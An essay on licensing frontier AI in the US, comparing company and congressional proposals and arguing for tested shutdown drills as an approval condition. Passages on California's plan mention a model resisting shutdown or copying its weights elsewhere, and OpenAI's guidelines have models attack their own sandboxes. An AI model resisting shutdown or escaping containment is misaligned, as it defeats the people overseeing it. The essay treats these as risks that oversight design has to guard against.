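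Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards. He had earlier favoured only transparency laws because the risks were too unclear to regulate precisely, but he changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity. Two days after he published the essay, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models.

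The framework is more cautious than the essay. It offers lawmakers a range of options, and in one of them an agency could act only if it found one of these violations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published its required reports or evaluations.
- The outside evaluator wasn't qualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

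The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions but could discourage honesty, because a developer that reported a serious risk would give the agency grounds to stop it. The framework includes penalties for misleading statements to counter this.

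By autumn, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill with a narrower power to block models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend one. A law like this would probably have prevented the June order, since the department issued it without going to court.

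| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with the most capable models, with no figure given | Those that train models with over 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | The largest developers |
| Main outside tester | CAISI, before public release | An independent evaluator, at regular intervals | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
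| Who could stop a model | Nobody, on the basis of the evaluation | An agency, possibly only through a court | A federal judge |
| Grounds for stopping it | None | The violations listed above | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Effect on state laws about the same risks | Federal law would override them | Federal law could override them only if it was at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures | Federal law would override some of them |

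Neither company's plan is strictly a licence. Under OpenAI's, a developer has to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model but doesn't have to pass it. Under Anthropic's, a developer can release a model without permission, and the burden of proof shifts to the government, which has to find a reason to stop it. If the evidence is unclear, a licensing authority can refuse permission, but an agency that has to persuade a judge will probably lose.

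### How approval works for drugs

Many supporters of licensing cite how the FDA approves new drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how far this comparison works in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it. Under this definition, neither a testing requirement alone nor a permit granted without tests is approval regulation.

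A drug company usually tests a new molecule on animals first. Phase I trials then test it in a small number of people, mainly for toxicity, and Phases II and III test its safety and effectiveness in larger groups of patients. The FDA monitors these trials. The company then submits a huge file of evidence, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the FDA can require more trials, change the warnings or take the drug off the market.

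The power to refuse also changes what companies do before they apply. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would need for itself, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company has a reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. AI developers would have a similar reason, since they replace their leading models even more often.

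Drug approval depends on conditions that AI meets only partly. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company, measure the risks, and know when someone is developing or testing a product. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying the FDA's model would suit frontier AI poorly. They think governments could overcome some of the difficulties by experimenting with rules and improving tests. They don't judge whether approval works well for drugs.

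Their conditions are a useful check on the argument for requiring permission before release. That argument depends on five claims:

1. Some harms from AI would be too large or irreversible for lawsuits afterwards to be an adequate remedy.
2. The law can define what needs a licence, even though developers update and combine models.
3. Tests can separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones before release.
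4. Authorities can enforce the rule against open-weight and foreign models.
5. The extra safety is worth the delay, the cost and the advantage to established companies.

### Whether lawsuits are enough

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the expected damage prevented would be five times the cost. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, and compensation can't reverse deaths.

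Hawley now puts more weight on liability. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that AI agents are "a product" and that companies that make them recklessly should pay for the damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. In October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would expose developers to criminal charges as well as lawsuits if they had reason to know an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions.

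This partly solves the problem with lawsuits, because an executive may fear prison even if the company couldn't pay for the damage. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to block developers that commit or attempt hacking offences, which could sometimes prevent harm. But the bill covers only hacking, and a prosecutor would have to show what the developer knew. A developer that avoided testing its agent might therefore be harder to convict than one that tested it thoroughly and recorded the danger.

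Critics can also object that harm on this scale is still a prediction. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Supporters reply that waiting for the first catastrophe would defeat the purpose of licensing. This is a good reply if there is evidence that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a test in which it gives real help with a biological weapon, but it doesn't justify licensing models merely because they are new or large.

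A government can use both licensing and liability. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many industries have both, and under Anthropic's framework, following the federal rules wouldn't by itself protect a developer from lawsuits. The case for adding a licence is strongest for a small class of harms, such as mass deaths, that no court could remedy.

### What the licence would cover

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but a frontier model's risk depends partly on its safeguards and the tools it can use, and both can change overnight. A regulator that licensed only the weights would have treated Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as identical, despite Fable's stronger safeguards. If it licensed complete systems, it might have to examine thousands of products that other companies built on the same model.

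A fixed threshold for computing power also becomes less accurate over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about two years. The newer model would fall below the threshold in S. 2938 without being any less dangerous. The bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. That requirement would prevent officials from extending the law by themselves, but it could leave an outdated threshold in force for years.

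It can also be unclear who needs the licence, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third run it. S. 2938 covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold. A small company that adapted a large open-weight model might therefore have to join the testing programme or pay $1 million a day.

Drug law offers a partial solution. The company that applies for approval, called the "sponsor", prepares and submits the evidence, whether or not it discovered the drug. An AI law could make the original developer responsible for the model and its ordinary updates, and require a new sponsor for any version that someone else has altered beyond a set limit. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the law helped make drugs easy to identify by creating categories such as "investigational new drug". A legal definition of a frontier model can be useful even if it doesn't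 match a natural boundary.

Under a sensible rule in Anthropic's framework, a developer must publish new safety documents if a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or if the developer releases it with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. A licensing law could use the same rule to decide when a developer needs new permission for an updated model. Somebody would still have to define "materially", and the developer would usually be the first to know whether a model met that definition.

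Another option is to regulate the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) recommends choosing which developers to regulate by characteristics such as their spending on AI research. This avoids arguments over which version of a model is a new product, and it can cover models that a company uses only internally. But if the law licensed whole companies, revoking a licence could stop all of a company's products at once, and a regulator might be reluctant to do that over one unsafe model.

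Defining which models need a license therefore seems manageable, at least while there are only a few frontier developers. Any definition will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so the law needs a quick way to correct it.

### Whether tests can justify a decision

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have developed measurements and statistics for that risk. The sample-size formula for shutdown tests also applies fairly well to drug trials. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a serious reaction, regulators can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar patients would have one.

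There is no equivalent of a drug trial for a model that might help someone build a weapon. A tester can ask it 3,000 questions, but these aren't a random sample of what attackers will try. Carpenter and Ezell describe this as Knightian uncertainty, in which people can't assign reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes and may not even be able to list them. They also note that harm from AI may spread from one system or user to others, so one wrong approval could be far more serious than one patient's bad reaction to a drug.

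Even a fairly good test would produce many wrong decisions if dangerous models were rare. Suppose that one model in 20 is too dangerous to release, and that a test fails 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, the regulator would refuse about 14, of which only four would be dangerous, and would license one dangerous model. A handful of developers releasing a few models a year would give the regulator very little data to estimate these error rates.

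In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues (2023) doubt that governments have the technical and institutional capacity to run a licensing system. Smith supports licensing but concedes that the science of evaluation is "very much in its infancy" and that developers still discover new capabilities and safety problems after release. He therefore wants models tested during training and both before and after deployment.

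One reply is that licensing would improve the tests. The FDA's standards developed together with the science rather than starting with modern clinical trials. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the agency's ability to set rules for testing depends heavily on its power to refuse approval. Under S. 2938, developers would have to cooperate, but they would have less reason to produce persuasive evidence because no decision would depend on it.

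A regulator can also refuse a licence without claiming to know how dangerous a model is. Three of the four grounds in Anthropic's framework concern missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator or inadequate access, which officials can check much more easily than the risk of a catastrophe. The rule would encourage developers to test properly, but a developer could satisfy it and still release a dangerous model, just as Boeing released a dangerous aircraft that had passed a long certification.

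This is the weakest of the five claims. Today's tests can justify stopping a model that clearly provides dangerous help or that nobody has examined properly, but not certifying a model as safe. People might mistake a licence for such a certification.

### Open-weight and foreign models

In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that licensing can't keep dangerous capabilities away from determined people for long. The cost of training a model with a given capability keeps falling, so more and more people can build one. A government would need very intrusive monitoring of computers to stop them all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defending against attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI.

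An American law could apply to American open-weight models before their release, as S. 2938 would. It couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, and someone in the United States could download them within hours. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer that trained a model in secret. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug makers, by contrast, have trouble hiding their work because trials involve hospitals and funding agencies, and the law requires companies to register a drug before testing it on people.

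Training a leading model leaves some evidence because it requires a large data centre full of specialised chips. Smith's proposed licence for data centres would require their owners to check what customers were training. This could work while only a few companies can afford such facilities, but would become less useful as the cost of training a dangerous model fell.

Customers can also help enforce a rule. Health insurers generally won't pay for treatment from unlicensed providers or for drugs that aren't on an approved list, which makes illegal drugs harder to sell. Cloud companies and large businesses could similarly refuse to use unlicensed AI models. OpenAI's blueprint would prohibit federal agencies from using frontier systems, including foreign ones, that have not gone through a recognised evaluation. A Chinese developer that wanted American government customers would then have to submit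 its model, but the prohibition wouldn't deter criminals.

A licence can usually only delay the spread of a capability. If open-weight models matched the leading closed models after nine months, refusing a licence would keep a capability from criminals for about nine months at most. The delay could still be worthwhile if software companies used it to repair vulnerabilities or hospitals used it to prepare for an attack. About half of Anthropic's framework concerns preparations of this kind, which would help against an attack "wherever the capability originates".

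The delay caused by a licence would achieve much less if nobody used the time to prepare. It could make things worse if a foreign developer took the lead and was less careful than the American one. Supporters therefore need to show both that a licence would cause a delay and what the delay would be for.

### Delay, cost and competition

Amodei wants an aviation-style system for AI models, but in the same essay he complains about delays in approving drugs. He writes that a drug usually takes seven or eight years to get through the process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates won't work. These positions are compatible, because he thinks AI models are becoming more dangerous while AI could make new drugs safer. Still, his complaint shows that an approval system can last long after its assumptions begin to look outdated.

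Carpenter and Ezell say that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the tests beforehand, with only a small part coming from the regulator's decision. An AI regulator that made decisions quickly could likewise still run a slow system if it required months of testing. If a review took three months and a developer replaced its leading model every year, users would go without each model for a quarter of the time it would have been the newest.

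A legal deadline can limit the delay. But if developers may go ahead when CAISI misses the deadline, as OpenAI proposes, Congress could weaken the system just by underfunding CAISI. If developers had to wait instead, an understaffed CAISI could delay the whole industry. A short extension, followed by a court hearing, would reduce both problems.

Fixed costs would burden smaller companies more. If meeting the licence conditions cost $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of that revenue on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.1%. Thresholds protect companies that stay small, but Khan warns that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan could work as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Government funding for a new company's first evaluation would help, although it wouldn't shorten the wait.

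Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration can itself be dangerous. If thousands of products run on two or three licensed models, a flaw in one of them affects far more people at once. Diversity among developers makes a shared flaw less likely.

Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation may be feasible partly because a market has only a few companies, which a regulator can watch. A more competitive AI industry would be healthier in some ways but harder to license. A licensing authority might therefore come to prefer a market with few developers, even if the law required it to encourage competition.

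Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends mostly on how the licensing scheme is designed. Licensing perhaps a dozen models a year, with a deadline and help for new companies, might impose only a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. It would be hard to defend requiring a licence for every adaptation of a large model, because that would burden many harmless products and leave the regulator less time for the dangerous ones.

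### Who benefits from licensing

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. In September, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, WLRN reported. The economist George Stigler had offered an answer in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors.

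American airlines are a standard example. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly between states and what they could charge, and it admitted no new major airlines. But the board judged whether the public needed another airline, while a separate body judged whether aircraft were safe. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against letting an AI regulator consider whether the market needs another model than against a safety test that any company can take.

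Regulatory capture can also happen through expertise. If only developers understand the newest models, officials will rely on them to write the tests, and may hope to work for them later. Hawley told the September hearing that he opposed letting AI companies write the regulations. Anthropic partly anticipated this concern in its framework, which suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random. But Anthropic is itself a developer, and it wrote both this framework and a later bill.

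The companies' commercial interests don't all point the same way:

- OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams and large revenues, so they could meet a licence's conditions more easily than a new rival. Both would also benefit from one set of federal rules in place of many state laws.
- OpenAI would gain from its own plan in particular, because an official evaluation could reassure customers without giving anyone the power to stop a sale.
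- Anthropic sells itself as a careful developer, and strict rules would make its rivals pay for similar precautions. Since June it also has a strong reason to want limits on what the government can do to it.
- Companies that publish open weights have the most to lose from a licence, because they can't withdraw a model after release. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.
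- Investors in AI start-ups, such as Andreessen Horowitz, another opponent of SB 1047, lose money if new companies have to wait for permission.
- IBM, which sells AI systems to other businesses, told the hearing at which Altman spoke in 2023 that the law should regulate particular uses of AI instead of creating a licensing agency.

These interests are a reason to check a company's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Airlines benefit from rules that keep unsafe competitors out of the air, and so do their passengers. Looking at which details a company asks for is more useful. OpenAI supported licensing in general terms in 2023, but it opposed SB 1047 a year later and now rejects a power to block releases. Anthropic supports that power, but its draft bill would make it hard to use.

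Khan warns that Congress could override state AI laws immediately, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. Developers would then face fewer duties than before the federal law passed. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal regulator was ready to make decisions.

Politicians can capture a regulator too. An administration could use licences to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the June order as a sign that the administration is newly willing to exert control over the industry. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold all models of similar capability to the same standard, and would give developers a fast appeal to a court. An independent commission like the one in the California initiative might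 resist political pressure better than a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, although politicians would still appoint its members.

### Prospects in Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators, including the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, discussed a compromise between licensing and liability. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators also considered giving federal courts a role if the government wanted to block an unsafe model. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

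The November elections made an AI bill more likely, but not necessarily one that requires licences. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants strong requirements for outside evaluation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, while Cruz hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

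Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump said in September that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, and AP reported in December that he still objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

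## Making a tested shutdown a condition of approval

Nobody can yet test a frontier model well enough to certify that it is safe, which is the main weakness in the case for licensing these models. Testing whether a company can shut its model down is much easier, so a licensing authority could approve a launch only after the company passes a shutdown test, and require it to repeat the test on a schedule. A company that failed or missed a test would have to restrict the service until it passed.

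The rule on lapsed tests matters because hidden faults accumulate between tests. Under the NRC's template for nuclear plants, an overdue test generally counts as a failure to meet the condition, unless the operator completes it within a grace period. The AI Kill Switch Act creates nearly the opposite incentive, because its grace period for defects favours companies that don't test.

Unlike Anthropic in June, developers would also know the test and the consequences in advance. But a pass would show only that the company can stop the service once somebody raises an alarm. An agent could do serious damage before then, so an authority would still need to set conditions on what the model may do while it runs.

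### The closest proposals

No government appears to have made a tested shutdown a condition of approval for frontier AI, though parts of the idea have been around since 2023. That May, Microsoft published a white paper calling for "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, the water system and city traffic. People would always be able to regain control, and the government would define which systems needed brakes, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft President Answers the Question ‘How Do We Best Govern AI?’*.

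Microsoft's white paper proposed requiring operators of AI systems that control infrastructure to test the systems' safety brakes regularly. Operators could run these systems only in licensed data centres, which could also apply the brakes as a second layer of protection. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reported that the white paper also called for licensing powerful foundation models. But Microsoft combined brake tests with licensing only for infrastructure, so an agent that broke into other companies' computers wouldn't have needed safety brakes unless it also controlled something like a power grid.

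California's November report recommends that large developers demonstrate they can shut down their models, whatever the models are used for. The governor wants "verified risk-containment protocols" for this. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that developers would prepare the protocols with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, and independent technical bodies would test them periodically.

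In the podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which supports the plan, Wiblin explains that developers would also have to look for ways a shutdown could fail. The model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, or outsiders might get into the shutdown controls. If a company couldn't prove it complied with the rules, a court could bar it from developing models further until it could. This is close to a licence condition, except that someone would first have to take the company to court.

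Wiblin points out that if the legislature passes the plan next year, the law would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for an earlier stage, training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In these runs, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards it for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal because new and complex behaviour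 emerges at each level of capability.

Much of what OpenAI wants documented concerns containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would use models from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to hold those models. An urgent alert would call a staff member and automatically pause the run. The guidelines cover only training, so they don't require a company to show that it can stop a product already on sale.

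OpenAI has since extended the idea to its own deployments. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. This resembles a licence, but OpenAI issues it to itself and can change the rules. The company did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the reviews can have consequences.

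| Proposal | Who witnesses the test | How often | What counts as a pass | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's safety brakes | Unclear. The government would make sure that operators test | Regularly | Effective brakes, with no figure | Unclear |
| California's recommendation | An independent evaluator | Periodically, with no interval reported | No figure reported | A court could restrict further development |
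| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's own reviewers, with oversight by a board committee | Before training continues and at each later stage | Protections that OpenAI considers sufficient | The model doesn't advance |

### An illustrative condition

To be enforceable, a condition needs specific figures where these proposals use general terms. In an invented example, a company sells AI agents that carry out tasks for customers. It runs 30,000 of them at a time, with 14,000 on cloud A, 10,000 on cloud B and 6,000 on cloud C. The authority requires the company to be able to stop 99% of them within ten minutes.

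The condition for operation, written like a nuclear technical specification, might require the company to be able to stop at least 99% of the agents running on each cloud within ten minutes of an alarm. Within an hour, it would have to be able to stop the rest and cancel every credential the agents held. The condition would apply whenever the service accepts customers' tasks.

Without the words "on each cloud", a company could pass the test while leaving every agent on one cloud running. If cloud C ran 250 of the 30,000 agents, the company could stop none of them and still have stopped 99.2% of the total.

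| Required test | When |
|---|---|
| Automatically stop a set of harmless test agents on each cloud | Every 7 days, and before an update reaches all customers |
| Hold a full drill on all three clouds, which an outside tester starts without warning | At random times, on average every 3 months and never more than 6 months apart |

| Situation | What the company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
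| One cloud fails | Stop starting agents on that cloud | 1 hour |
| | Show that the other clouds don't have the same fault | 24 hours |
| | Repair the fault and pass a retest | 7 days |
| Two or three clouds fail | Stop starting agents on every cloud | 1 hour |
| | Repair the faults and pass a retest | 7 days |
| A test is overdue | Carry it out, or treat the untested clouds as failed | 24 hours |
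| The company misses a deadline for repair | Stop all agents on the failed clouds | 24 hours |

The authority assigns the tester, who counts the running agents from the cloud companies' usage records, not from the list the company's own staff use to stop them. If a full drill is overdue because the tester is unavailable, the company can run and record one itself, which keeps its permission valid for another 30 days. Companies may need this exception often at first, since Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

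### A failed drill and the retest

The tester raises the alarm at three on a Sunday morning. All the agents on clouds A and B stop within four minutes. Cloud C rejects the stop command because the credential that authorises it expired two days earlier, after the last weekly test. The engineer on call gets a new credential from the cloud company, and C's agents stop at minute 25. Staff cancel the last of the agents' own credentials at minute 50.

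The company met the one-hour limit but failed the ten-minute one. After ten minutes, it had stopped 24,000 of the 30,000 agents (80%), but none of those on cloud C. The average stopping time was only 8.2 minutes (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 25), so the company would seem to have passed if it reported only the average. In a real emergency, the extra 15 minutes on C could cost about $150 million at the rate Knight Capital lost money in 2012.

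The company must now stop launching agents on cloud C within an hour. Customers can still use the service on A and B if those clouds have room. Within 24 hours the company has to check when the credentials for A and B expire, because the same mistake could disable all three stop commands at once. If it moves C's work to A and B, those clouds will run 25% more agents than in the drill, so it should then repeat the automatic test there under the heavier load.

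Renewing the credential would let C pass another drill the next day, but the credential might expire again in a year. The retest therefore has to show that the company has fixed the cause of the failure. The tester could deliberately cancel C's main credential and require the company to stop the agents with a backup.

One success would be weak evidence that the repaired command is reliable, so the authority could ask for the 29 successes in a row needed to support a claim of 90% reliability. The company could load 6,000 harmless programs onto C and stop them, repeating this every four hours. The 29 trials would take nearly five days. If the repair took one day, about a day would be left for a full drill with a night-time alarm. If any trial failed, the company would have to fix the fault and restart the count. It would then probably miss the deadline and have to stop any agents still working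 on C.

Even this retest would show little about how reliably staff respond to an alarm. A regulator would still need separate tests in which people try to break into the shutdown controls, like the tests in California's plan.

### Difficulties in practice

Drills disrupt paying customers. Four half-hour drills a year would interrupt the service for two hours in total. A company that promises 99.9% availability can be down for almost nine hours a year, so the drills would fit within that limit. At 99.99%, it can be down for only 53 minutes, so it would have to exclude drills from the promise. Agents that save their work regularly could resume after a drill instead of starting again.

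Stopping one cloud at a time would be less disruptive, since the others could take over its work, but it would miss faults that appear only when all three stop together, such as a login service that can't handle so many requests. Real shutdowns can replace some drills. The NRC's template lets an unplanned event count as a test if the equipment met the test's criteria. UA.News reports that under California's plan, the state's emergency services office would investigate after every shutdown order. Its findings could help determine whether the shutdown counts as a test.

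Companies may also prepare for a test they know is coming. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI company could distort the results of a shutdown drill without cheating so deliberately, by putting its best engineers on duty that day and renewing every credential the night before.

Random timing makes such preparation harder. If the tester holds one drill in each quarter and it falls in the first week, staff can relax for almost three months. In the example, the tester could instead give each day a one-in-90 chance of a drill. This produces about four drills a year, and a drill yesterday doesn't make one today any less likely. There is about a 13% chance of no drill in any given 180-day period, so the schedule also has a maximum interval.

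Restrictions after a failure give the company a reason to hide faults it finds itself. A regulator could reduce this temptation by punishing concealment heavily and not fining a company that reports a fault promptly and repairs it on time. The company would still have to restrict the affected cloud, so it would still have some reason to hide the fault.

A company that updates its system several times a day can't hold a full drill after each update. It could instead release each update to a small share of agents, stop those agents automatically, and continue the release only if they all stop in time. An update that adds a new cloud, or lets agents act on a new kind of outside system, would need a full drill of that part before customers could use it.

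The company would usually decide which updates are that important, and it could misjudge one, as the owner of San Onofre did. The tester could check a random sample of updates and compare the software on every server, which might also reveal forgotten code like Knight's.

Some customers can't safely lose the service for even ten minutes. If a hospital uses the agents to assign beds, a drill could delay treatment. The tester could have the hospital switch to its fallback and begin the drill only once the fallback is working. The company would have to ask customers whether they need this protection before they connect, and keep an up-to-date list of those that do.

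The authority could also make a working fallback a condition of using the service for critical work. Without that rule, so many hospitals and power grids might depend on a company that the authority could not restrict it, even if it repeatedly failed shutdown drills. The authority could refuse approval at the start for uses that have no adequate fallback.
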